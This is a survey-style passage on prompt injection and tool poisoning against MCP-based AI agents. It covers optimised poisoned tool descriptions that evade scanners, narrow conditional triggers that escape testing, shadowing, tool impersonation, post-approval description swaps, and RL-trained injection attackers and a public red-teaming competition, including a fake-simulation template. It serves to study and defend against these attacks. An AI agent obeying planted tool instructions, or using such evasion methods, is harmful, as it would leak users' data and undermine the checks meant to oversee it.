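Comparisons across model generations on a single benchmark are more informative. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average success for five attacks that relied on the wording of a description was 0 to 18 percentage points lower on the newer models. These attacks were designed to make the agent call the malicious tool itself, so they are closer to false advertising than to shadowing.

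### Searching for descriptions that look harmless

In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of implicit triggers. The attacker knows which tools the legitimate server offers but can't see users' requests, so a model first invents requests that would normally lead the agent to a particular tool. The goal is a tool description that makes the agent respond to such requests by calling a different, more powerful tool.

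The search uses three models. The first writes five versions of the description. The second plays the agent on the invented requests, and a version earns a point each time this agent calls the attacker's target and half a point each time it calls the poisoned tool. The third inspects each version, and any that looks malicious loses points equal to half the number of requests. The best version goes back to the first model with an explanation of what failed or looked suspicious, for up to three rounds.

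The researchers tested the optimised descriptions on the 548 implicit cases from *MCPTox*. ASR rose most on GPT-3.5-turbo, from 48.2% with the handwritten descriptions to 84.2% with the optimised ones. The starting figure is odd, because *MCPTox* reports only 1.2% for the same model and template. The rise on o1-mini, from 59.5% to 82.9%, is easier to trust because *MCPTox* reports a similar starting figure of 56.7%. ASR hardly changed on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

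The optimised descriptions were also harder to detect. With o1-mini as the detector, a scanner called AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the handwritten descriptions and 1.0% of the optimised ones. A second detection method flagged 77.4% and 31.4%, respectively.

These attacks therefore don't depend on suspicious wording. The search removed much of what the detectors reacted to, and the attacks became more effective on most models. A model that had learned to resist tool poisoning by reacting to the same wording would probably miss many of the optimised descriptions, but Li and colleagues did not test such a model.

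### Triggers that a test can miss

*MCPTox* found that instructions in a tool description almost never worked without some kind of trigger, so conditional triggers are more a range than a separate family of attacks. They run from rules that apply to every file operation to rules that apply only when the user mentions Oslo and an invoice in the same request.

Narrow triggers are hard to find by trial. If a fraction p of tasks meets the condition, the chance that at least one of n random tasks does is

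$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each task has a 1% chance of setting off the trigger, a tester who tries 100 tasks has a 63% chance of setting it off at least once. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 300 tasks.

Setting off the trigger may not be enough, because the model may not obey every time. If it obeys with probability q when the condition holds, the chance of seeing at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - pq)^n.$$

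If 1% of random tasks trigger an attack and the model obeys one triggered attack in five, the measured attack success rate (ASR) would be 0.2%. A test of 100 tasks would have only an 18% chance of showing at least one successful attack, and a 95% chance would take about 1,500 tasks.

A useful test therefore measures ASR only on tasks that meet the condition. *MCPTox* does this, since each request was written to trigger the rule. Testers can do the same if they can read the tool description, but not if they can only watch the agent's behaviour.

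In training, too, an agent that would obey the Oslo rule behaves exactly like one that wouldn't on 99% of tasks, so both earn the same reward on those tasks. To discourage obedience to the rule, a developer has to build training tasks that meet its condition.

The type of trigger can matter as much as its presence. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests instructions that an agent picks up and then acts on in response to a later request. On two Qwen3.5 models, attacks that waited for a particular tool call succeeded 12% of the time. Success rates were 82% and 88% for attacks that waited for a time cue, and 72% and 78% for those that needed two cues together. A benchmark with only tool-call triggers would have made these models look fairly safe. The study's guard models screen tool outputs, so these results are evidence about tool outputs and not about tool definitions.

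*Defusing Explosive Prompts* compares immediate and conditional versions of the same instruction, again in text that the agent retrieves. Frontier models that refused the immediate version almost every time carried out the conditional version 16.5% of the time on average. Resistance to an immediate instruction evidently doesn't extend fully to the same instruction with a condition attached. Detectors that screen retrieved text were more successful, cutting attack success from 34.3% to about 8% after training on conditional examples.

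Work on triggers in tool poisoning is more recent. *SEAL* (2026) describes a trigger-based attack on agents through their tools and notes that many earlier studies relied on obvious attacks and neglected conditional ones.

### Rules about another server's tool

Shadowing is possible because MCP doesn't isolate servers from one another by default, so the model reads all their descriptions together. In the variants Shen and colleagues list, the rule can appear in a description or a tool output, and it can make the model add a parameter the user never mentioned, such as an extra address that receives a hidden copy of an email.

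*Same Payload, Different Channel* includes 24 shadowing cases. Each has two harmless-looking tools, and the description of one contains an instruction about the other. In some cases the user's task calls for the tool with the poisoned description, while in others that tool is a background "rule" tool that the user never needs. The researchers compared how often models obeyed the instruction when it was in the tool description and when it was in the user's message.

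On average, agent-native models obeyed the shadowing instruction 13.3 percentage points less often when it was in the description, and general models obeyed it 27.9 points less often. For the paper's ordinary poisoned descriptions, the reductions were 7.1 and 44.0 points. The difference between the two groups is therefore much smaller for shadowing, and it may be due to chance, since the changes for the five agent-native models ranged from a 52.8-point decrease to a 12.5-point increase.

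In the user's version, the request is made in passing, such as asking the agent to do a second thing whenever it does the first. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed most of these requests, which Syed and Yasaei treat as an outlier that distorts its score. But obeying the user is correct when the extra action is harmless. No model came near the 100-point difference that perfect source discipline would produce.

### Tools that models mistake for one another

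*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "shadowing" in a second sense, for an attack in which a malicious tool copies a legitimate tool's name or description and receives the calls meant for it. This attack needs no hidden instruction.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often five models chose an attacker's tool over a legitimate one. The legitimate server offered a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it. The attacker's server offered a second tool, and the researchers varied its name, description and parameters. They tried each combination 50 times per model, using ten versions of the user's request. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool.

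| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description, matching parameters | 6% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Different name, description claiming official approval, matching parameters | 0% | 4% | 20% | 42% | 50% |

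Copying a tool's name did almost no harm unless the parameters matched too. When everything matched, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user which tool to use in 94% of trials, while the other models mostly chose the attacker's tool. A random choice would pick the attacker's tool about half the time, so the 100% rates may come from the order of the tools or from how the software handled duplicate names.

Half of the requests emphasised the trusted destination or the intended provider, but a model can't act on that if the tool definitions don't identify the provider. Injection-resistant training would not help, because the copied description contains no instruction to resist. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that the client has to attach a verified provider identity to each tool. Source discipline depends on the same information, since a model can't judge an instruction by its source without knowing the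 source.

### Why cutting off one server is not enough

Dongol (2026) proved in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a host cannot stop shadowing by disabling the malicious server as soon as the model has read its descriptions.

The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same restrictions on its tools but never obeys untrusted text. Let leak(s₁, s₂) mean that an agent has two runs with the same attacker's text but different user secrets, s₁ and s₂, and that the attacker can tell these runs apart. The agent counts as secure if, for every pair of secrets,

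$$\text{leak}_{\text{agent}}(s_1, s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{leak}_{\text{reference}}(s_1, s_2).$$

An assistant may therefore reveal what its task would reveal anyway, such as free times to someone requesting a meeting, but an injection must not let the attacker learn anything more.

In the model of shadowing, the agent reads the malicious server's descriptions first. A trusted mail server has a separate sending tool for each recipient, and the attacker sees only mail sent to their own address. Without a defence, the agent sends the user's message to that address, while the reference agent writes only to the person the user chose. Disabling the malicious server doesn't prevent this, because the harmful call goes to the trusted mail server.

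Disabling every tool except the one that writes to the user's chosen recipient makes the agent secure. This holds for any plan, no matter how often the model follows injected instructions, provided that each instruction makes a single call, none writes to the chosen recipient, and when the model follows them doesn't depend on the secrets. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified the result.

Dongol lists three simplifications in the models of tool poisoning and shadowing. In the model of key theft, the private key is already in the agent's memory, so no injected call has to read it. Each injected action is a separate call, whereas in Invariant Labs' attack the agent redirected the user's own email. The defence would block a redirected email too, but then the user's message would never arrive. Finally, the recipient is part of the tool's name, which isn't how most mail tools work.

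The framework also assumes that a trusted program carries out a plan fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text, whereas most MCP agents let the model choose each call as it goes. The result doesn't cover the advertisement in the weather example either. The advertisement goes to the recipient the user chose and reveals no secret, so the attack would pass through the one tool that stays enabled.

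### What a description may say about other tools

Training a model to ignore every mention of another tool would stop shadowing, but it would also break legitimate tools. For example, a weather tool's description may include an instruction to get coordinates from a map tool first, and a search tool's description may include one to use a different tool for private files.

Wording doesn't reliably separate these from attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which looked for suspicious patterns in descriptions, rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

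A more promising rule is that a tool's description should affect only tasks that use the tool. It resembles the aim of RAISED, the training method in which an attack should make no difference to what the agent does. Let T be the agent's other tool definitions, d the weather tool's definition, and B the distribution over how the agent carries out a task x. Then, for every task in which the weather tool has no part,

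$$B(x,\, T \cup \{d\}) \equiv B(x,\, T).$$

The request for coordinates passes because it matters only when the user wants a forecast, but the advertising instruction fails because it changes emails that have nothing to do with the weather. *MCPTox*'s implicit triggers and altered parameters also fail, since the poisoned tool has no legitimate role in those tasks. A developer could test the rule by running the same task with and without the extra tool.

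The explicit trigger is harder because the user does want the poisoned tool's function, and the tool's description calls for another tool first, just as the weather tool's does with the map. The model has to judge whether a forecast needs the extra call, since it may need coordinates but has no use for a private key.

Some instructions aimed at other tools are legitimate. A company might install a compliance tool so that its rules apply to all outgoing mail. That tool's description could be identical to an attacker's, so the model can only tell them apart if the user or the host has said that the compliance server has this authority.

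### Models with injection-resistant training

Dai and colleagues used cases from three benchmarks to test two Meta-SecAlign models on poisoned descriptions that change the arguments of a legitimate call. In MCP-SafetyBench, the poisoned description contains a standing rule and a story to justify it. In MCP Security Bench, the attack adds a parameter to a call the user asked for. The ranges below cover the study's four baseline attacks.

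| Benchmark | Cases | ASR, 8B model | ASR, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPTox* | 75 | 0–4% | 0–4% |
| MCP Security Bench | 16 | 6–25% | 0–6% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 18 | 6–39% | 6–28% |

The training probably doesn't explain the excellent *MCPTox* scores, because undefended Llama models were about as resistant. The standing rules were the most effective, at 39%, but that is only 7 of 18 cases.

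*AgentSafeEvo*'s training did include attacks through tool descriptions, but its researchers held out no family of tool poisoning.

The closest result on conditional triggers comes from *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, where delayed instructions in tool outputs succeeded 11.8% of the time against the larger Meta-SecAlign model. That model was trained only on immediate attacks, so much of its resistance seems to have carried over, but enough delayed attacks succeeded to matter to a patient attacker.

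No published study appears to have trained a model on some kinds of tool poisoning and then tested it on conditional triggers or shadowing that the training left out. The harmless cases in such a test would need to include legitimate cross-tool instructions, such as a forecast tool's instruction to get coordinates from another tool first. Otherwise, a model that ignored every mention of another tool would get a perfect score, even though it could no longer complete tasks that depend on those instructions.

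## Descriptions that change after approval

When the weather server replaces its approved description with a poisoned one, the client loads the new text without asking the user to approve it, because the tool's name hasn't changed. According to Shen and colleagues, current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), who propose a security extension to MCP called ETDI, write that clients typically tie approval to the tool's name or to the session and don't check the whole definition again before each call.

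A changed description can arrive during a session, through the same update notices that legitimate servers use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a code editor, which might offer different tools for different file types. The change can also arrive between sessions, inside the software. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points to servers that users start with `npx` and `uvx`, which download a fresh copy for each run. An attacker who updates the package can reach its users the next time they start the server.

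A server can also change its code without changing the description. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them, under the same version number. People also call this a rug pull, but it isn't tool poisoning, because the model reads the same description as before.

### Why the model can't detect the change

When a tool's description changes after the user approves it, the model responds to whichever version the client supplies. With fixed weights, the probability of each response depends only on that description and the rest of the context, such as the user's request and the other tools' definitions.

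After the change, the client supplies only D₁, so the model responds according to p(y | x, D₁). If the server had used D₁ from the first day, the model would have received the same input and responded in the same way. Therefore

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{changed}}(D_1) = \text{ASR}_{\text{from the start}}(D_1).$$

The approval of D₀ is in the client's records and the user's memory, but not in the model's input. Training only changes how a model responds to its input, so it can't make the model respond differently to two identical inputs.

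A test in which the model reads only the new description therefore measures resistance to the new wording. A Base64 string in that description makes it a test of encoded attacks, and a rule about the mail tool makes it a test of shadowing. Post-approval change can't serve as a held-out attack family in such a test, because a model trained on the plain poisoned description has already seen this input. A good score wouldn't show how the model handles changes.

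Song and colleagues tested three other kinds of attack on five models, with 30 attempts each. They ran no separate test of rug pulls because they reasoned similarly that these work like the other attacks once the user has trusted the server.

Changing the description after approval still helps the attacker, who can show reviewers and users a clean version and choose when to replace it. The model's resistance to injection doesn't affect this advantage, which comes from getting past checks by people and software.

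### Experiments that include a change

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* divides these attacks into changes after approval, rollbacks to an older version with known flaws, and gradual expansion over many sessions. According to the paper, only one of three existing benchmarks covers the first type even partially, and none covers the other two.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists rug pulls among its 20 attack types. It contains 245 cases built on real MCP servers, each with a single attack. But the attack is in place before the agent starts its task, so the model never sees the earlier version. For the model, any case with a changed description is therefore the same as ordinary tool poisoning.

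Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, tested changed descriptions separately from ordinary poisoned ones. In each trial, the model chose a tool once in a fresh context, without first reading the approved description. The table shows the share of tool calls blocked.

| Tool description | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10% | 5% | 3% |
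| Poisoned | 60% | 49% | 42% |
| Changed after approval | 73% | 64% | 59% |

If the model saw only the new text, it could not have known the description had changed, so suspicion of the change cannot explain the gap of 13 to 17 points. Wording is one possible cause. In the paper's examples, a poisoned weather tool asks for "relevant user context for accuracy", while a changed notification tool logs user data "for verification". The researchers also tested changed descriptions under looser validation. A fair comparison would use the same text in both rows, and the rates should then differ only by chance.

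*MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) partly tests a change during use. Its server behaves well in the first interactions and then turns malicious to steal data. The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 runs on Claude Desktop, 14 on Cursor and 11 on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1. The model may have had the earlier, harmless tool outputs in view, but the paper describes a change in the server's behaviour and doesn't mention a new description. In the one refusal it illustrates, Claude objected to a request for the weather in "README.md" because that isn't a city, not because it had noticed a change in the tool.

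Yang and colleagues also tested two defences that operate outside the model. Both cut the attack's success on Claude Desktop to zero. With one of them, the model explicitly refused only 60% of the time, so some attacks presumably failed for technical reasons. On OpenAI's platform, successes rose from 11 in 15 runs to 12 with one defence and 14 with the other. That is too few runs to show that the defences did harm, but they didn't solve the problem there.

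*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model left the recipient out of a tool call because the tool's description gave a safe default. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and announced the new tool list. The software kept the call as written, and all 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient. The model had correctly understood the only description it saw and had no chance to reconsider, so more training against injection would not have changed the result.

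### When both versions are visible

The same-context argument fails if the model can see that the description has changed. In a long session, the old description may still be in the conversation when the new one arrives. An agent with memory may have notes on how the tool used to work. A host could also flag to the model that the user has approved only an earlier version.

Training could then teach the model that an approval covers only what the user approved. This would add little in the weather example, since a model with good source discipline would ignore the weather tool's rule about mail whether it was old or new. The description's history matters more when the new text looks legitimate by itself. Suppose a company's compliance tool has permission to send a copy of every outgoing email to an archive, and the archive's address in the tool's description later changes. Either version would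 look fine alone, so the model would have a reason to stop and ask only if it compared the two.

An experiment could isolate this effect by keeping the malicious description the same and varying whether the model also sees the approved one:

$$\Delta = P(\text{obeys} \mid x, D_1) - P(\text{obeys} \mid x, D_0, D_1).$$

If Δ is zero, the model does not use the history. A positive Δ means seeing the earlier version makes the model more cautious. The test would also need harmless updates, such as a weather tool that starts requiring a country code. Otherwise, a model that distrusted every update would score well even though it would soon be unable to use its tools.

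Any notice of the change would have to come from the host. If the model accepted such notices from the server, an attacker could write in the new description that the user had already approved the change.

Seeing an earlier version of a tool may not help an agent without such training. *Experience Rot* (2026) compares agents whose experience comes from the current version of a tool with agents whose experience comes from an older one. The tools are a calendar, a task list and a mail client, and the changes are silent but not malicious. The definitions always match the running version, though some changes appear only in the documentation. The paper's subtitle, "Experienced Agents Fail Where Novices Succeed", summarizes the main result. Old habits can evidently survive a change in the tool. This doesn't show whether they would make an agent more or less likely to follow a new malicious instruction,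 and no published study appears to have trained a model on pairs of old and new descriptions to find out.

### Checking the definition outside the model

The main reason to handle post-approval changes outside the model is that the client can keep both versions of a description and compare them exactly. The checksum that Invariant Labs recommended detects any edit, in any language or encoding, and the client can withhold the new text until the user approves it.

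Bhatt and colleagues add proof of authorship. In their scheme, the tool's provider signs the whole definition, including its description, parameters, version number and permissions, with a private key. The client checks the signature against the provider's public key. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version number and a hash (a short fingerprint of the text). If the version number later changes, the client asks for approval again. It also asks again if the hash changes while the version number stays the same, which catches unannounced edits to the description. To handle rollbacks, the client can allow an older version, warn the user or block it.

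The design should stop a silent replacement if the client enforces it and the provider's key stays secret. Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype but report no attack success rates. They also assume that users will make sensible decisions when asked to approve a tool again, which Song and colleagues give some reason to doubt. Their 20 participants struggled to identify the four malicious servers in a set of 12, and interviews suggested that people grow tired of security alerts. An attacker could exploit that fatigue by making many small changes that each look too minor to refuse. This would be harder if the client showed users how the new text differs from the first approved version, not just the latest one.

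A signature also can't show that a description is harmless. The owner of the weather server can sign a poisoned description with a valid key on the first day, and a user who doesn't read it closely will approve it.

Jamshidi and colleagues measured how much signing helps against descriptions of this kind. Signing raised the share of poisoned descriptions blocked from 41.2% to 47.0%. Having a second language model inspect the descriptions raised it to 63.6%, and combining signing, inspection and simple rules raised it to 72.2%. The combination also reduced the share of tasks completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. The small gain from signing is unsurprising, since a signature check cannot recognise malicious text that its author signed.

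Their result for changed descriptions is more surprising. In a further test, the combined defence blocked only 74% of these attacks, and 15% led to an unsafe call. A check against the approved text should have caught every one. The paper's formula for the check, however, asks only whether the description has a valid signature:

$$\text{Verify}(PK, d, \text{sig}_d) = \text{True},$$

where PK is the public key, d the description and sig_d its signature. A provider who turns malicious can sign the new description too, and it will pass. That may not be what happened in the experiment, but it explains why Bhatt and colleagues' client stores the approved hash as well as checking the signature.

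*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes a system that instead signs "manifests", which are records of single tool calls with their parameters, permissions and time. The system rejected more than 98.7% of records that were expired, malformed, replayed or against policy. It protects a call from tampering after the model has made it. If a poisoned description has led the model to add an advertisement to an email, the resulting call is recent, well formed and probably within policy, so the system would sign it and let it through.

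### Checking the code

Comparing descriptions also misses changes in the code behind them. Kim and Kang found two releases of a Git server with the same relevant description. One release rejected a dangerous argument, and the other acted on it. Their system ties each waiting call to the tool version the model wrote it for. A different version may run the call only if an analysis of its code shows that the effect would still be acceptable. In a test with six waiting calls, the system completed the three that were still safe and blocked the three that would have made something private public. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six. The system doesn't try to stop prompt injection, so it would preserve a call that a poisoned description had caused.

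*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by discarding the provider's description and writing a new one from the tool's source code. The system first isolates the code that the tool can run. It then removes comments, shortens long names and filters out words of praise, since an attacker could use any of these to influence the new description. A language model describes the code that remains, and an agent uses the tool to test the description's claims. In one case, the draft said that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool returned an error instead, so the system corrected the description.

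This approach covers descriptions that were malicious from the start and ones the server swaps in later, because the model reads neither. It also seems practical. On 208 tasks with 52 real tools, agents with the generated descriptions completed 4.3% more tasks on average than agents with the originals. Generating each description took about 26 seconds and cost just over a cent.

Attackers can still try to influence the description through the code. *TRUSTDESC* tested this by planting misleading names to make agents favour a tool. Over 15 rounds of refinement, the attack succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time. The paper emphasises that the rate did not climb steadily, which suggests that repeated attempts helped the attacker little. The rate is still high, unless agents would have chosen the tool about half the time anyway. These attacks also aimed only to get a tool chosen, so they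 don't measure how often an instruction to leak data would survive the rewriting.

The larger limitation is that *TRUSTDESC* needs the source code and assumes that the code is not malicious. For a tool that runs on the user's own computer, the client can keep the version it analysed and generate a new description for each update. The client cannot inspect the code on a remote weather server, and the server's owner can change both the code and the description at any time. The client can still detect a new description by its hash, but the user or the model has to judge what the text says.

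## Whether a held-out test predicts resistance to a searching attacker

The owner of a tool server can change a tool's description at any time, so they can try different wordings and keep whichever works best. Held-out tests don't cover this attacker, because researchers choose the attack family in advance. A real attacker has no reason to stay within one family or to use one that researchers have already named.

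### The average attack and the best one

Let p(a) be the chance that attack a works on a particular model. A held-out test with m attacks estimates an average,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(a_i),$$

while someone who can search through a large set A of possible attacks gets closer to the maximum,

$$\max_{a \in A}\, p(a).$$

The average ASR across wordings of an attack can be low even when one wording always works. Suppose 99 of 100 wordings of the weather attack always fail and one always works. The ASR is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one good wording succeeds every time. If a model had perfect source discipline, even the best wording would have a low ASR, because the wording wouldn't matter. Searching for the best wording is therefore a harder test of source discipline than any fixed list of attacks.

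### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also gain from trying again without improving the attack. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.5% and 200 attempts, this gives

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63.$$

Real attempts are not independent, though. Some tasks are easy to attack and others almost impossible, so many of the repeats go to cases that will never break. When p varies from case to case,

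$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - (1-p)^n\big] \;\le\; 1 - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n,$$

which means that the simple formula overstates how many cases will break. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a 2025 model on a benchmark of strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan. The last column is what independent attempts would produce.

| Attempts | Reported ASR | If attempts were independent |
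|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts and far too high for a hundred. By then the easy cases had already fallen.

Two attacks with the same ASR can also differ in how many tasks they succeed on. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked GPT-5 through tool outputs on 80 pairs of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo. They ran four searches and tested each resulting injection six times. Injections tailored to a single pair succeeded 4.5% of the time, and general-purpose ones 4.7%. But the tailored injections succeeded at least once on about 14% of the pairs, and the general-purpose ones on 30%. If the 24 runs per pair had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every pair, both figures would have been nearly 70%.

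The formula can instead give too low a result when an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Someone who publishes a poisoned tool may care more about how many attempts succeed than about whether any do. If 10,000 users each run the tool once and the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, the expected number of victims is 50, whether or not the attempts are independent.

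### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a large public competition in which human attackers did this kind of searching. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Not counting duplicates, the 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

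Each participant saw an agent's conversation partway through a task, then wrote the text for one place in a tool output, a file or a web page. The aim was to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. Participants could not edit tool definitions or see them in full.

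The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often the agents did harm, because an attack that worked but was visible in the agent's final answer usually counted as a failure. Gemini, for example, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Drafts that participants never submitted for judging also counted as failures. But participants knew the agent's task and the exact tool call they needed, which most real attackers would not know.

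Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) over about 12,000 attempts, while Gemini failed in all 37. If the attempts against Opus 4.5 had been independent and evenly spread across the scenarios, it would have failed at least once in about 80% of them.

The competition also produced an attack family that researchers might not have thought to hold out. One participant wrote text telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, complete with a fake control panel. With small changes, this template produced 63 successful attacks in the researchers' collection, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios and 9 models. For most of the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but those against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped at about the time participants discovered templates that worked widely.

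An attack family that works well in one setting may work badly in another. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attack attempts into 27 strategies and ranked them separately for tool use, coding and computer use. Only one strategy appeared in the top three for more than one setting. A developer who holds out a family and tests it on coding tasks may therefore learn little about how well that family works against an email assistant.

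One of the targets, SecAlign-70B, had been trained to resist prompt injection by an openly documented method. This training had worked very well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues group the model with the other open-weight models, which they describe as generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

### What old attacks can show

After the competition, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario and ran all 2,679 of them against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, including SecAlign-70B. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models.

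Some of this pattern may exist because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. But it is hard to see how that would explain the zero.

Hofer and colleagues found a similar barrier with automated attacks. They used the small open model Qwen3-4B to optimise strings of odd tokens that are added around an instruction. The strings kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models, succeeding 22% to 36% of the time, but they succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

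When researchers build a test set from old attacks, most of those attacks will have been included because they beat weaker models. In the competition's collection, 2.5% of the attacks, or about 67, succeeded against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten it make up only 1.6% of the collection, but they worked again at least half the time, so they account for at least a third of its failures. Leaving them out would have made the same model look considerably safer.

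A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a strong model is safe, but a high one shows that the model is vulnerable to attacks anyone can copy. Old attacks also give a rough ranking of models. The Claude models did best both in the competition and on the fixed collection, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the competition, was not the weakest on the collection.

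The same caution applies to attacks that researchers write themselves. *INFUSE* has 56 such scenarios, with attacks in files, terminal output and similar places, and attack success rates across 19 models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. These rates help compare models on those attacks, but nobody revised the attacks in response to the models with the lowest rates.

### Attackers trained against defended models

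Human attackers are slow and expensive, so researchers also train models to search for attacks. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to attack Meta-SecAlign 8B. The attacker could only send text to the defended model and read the replies.

Strong defences make this kind of training difficult. Almost every attempt fails, so the attacker seizes on the few that work, writes more and more similar text, and stops exploring. *PISmith* changes the training in two ways. It rewards variety when the attacker's texts become too alike, most strongly while successes are rare. It also multiplies the weight of each success by

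$$\gamma = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar{r}}{\tau},$$

where r̄ is the share of recent attempts that worked, τ is a threshold, and γ_max is a constant such as 5. (Once r̄ reaches τ, the multiplier is 1.) When nearly everything fails, a single success has about five times its normal influence.

*PISmith* trained an attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 tasks that involved documents but no tools. The attacker succeeded on 87% of single attempts and in essentially every case within ten attempts, while fixed attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time. The same attacker trained on the same data with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 5% of the time. A developer who had tried only ordinary reinforcement learning would have concluded that a searching attacker was no more dangerous than fixed attacks.

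*Learning to Inject*, which reported the 21.9% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, deals with the shortage of successes differently. A second model compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so the attacker gets some feedback even when both fail. The attacker is a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and it gets up to 260 tries at each case.

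The next table sets fixed attacks beside searched ones. Except in the first row, the attacks were in tool outputs.

| Target and test | Fixed attacks | After search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 8B, document tasks | 4–7% | 87% | *PISmith* |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B, InjecAgent | 0–1% | 99% | *PISmith* |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, hard AgentDojo tasks | 0–3% | 22% | *Learning to Inject* |
| GPT-5-nano, InjecAgent | 0% | 95% | *PISmith* |
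| GPT-5-nano, AgentDojo | 0–2% | 11% | *Learning to Inject* |
| GPT-5-nano, AgentDojo | 0–2% | 24% | *PISmith* |

The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is imprecise. The percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 32, so 22% is probably seven cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 39%. InjecAgent is also easy to attack, because the agent only has to make one wrong decision, whereas AgentDojo requires it to call the right tool with the right arguments. Yin and colleagues left Meta-SecAlign 8B out of their AgentDojo test because it was too poor at the tasks.

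Even so, the fixed attacks predicted very little. GPT-5-nano's scores on them were close to zero throughout, while its ASR under search depended on the benchmark and the attacker. When Yin and colleagues added GitHub tasks to their attacker's training, its success rate on AgentDojo rose again, from 24% to 52%, so such rates depend on the attacker as much as on the model.

Held-out families can be just as uninformative. In the RETA experiments, Meta-SecAlign nearly matched RETA on them but did much worse under adaptive attack.

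*Learning to Inject* argues that attacks found by reinforcement learning lie outside the training distribution of any defence trained on a fixed set of examples. That is a fair description of the problem, but such defences don't necessarily fail. The 70-billion-parameter model still resisted most of the attacks found by search.

### Stronger models under search

Hofer and colleagues' results look much better for the defender. Their most effective attack was a tree search in which one language model writes injections, another scores the agent's response, and the first revises the best candidates. It succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B but only 4.7% on GPT-5. Neither model had a separately published defence like SecAlign, though Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI had equipped GPT-5 to resist injection.

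The gap between 4.7% and *PISmith*'s 95% on GPT-5-nano has several possible causes. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than GPT-5-nano, AgentDojo is harder to attack than InjecAgent, and the tree search never updates the attacker's weights. The choice of attacker clearly matters, since success against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write the general-purpose attacks instead of GPT-5. A developer who tested only with GPT-5-mini would have understated the success rate more than tenfold.

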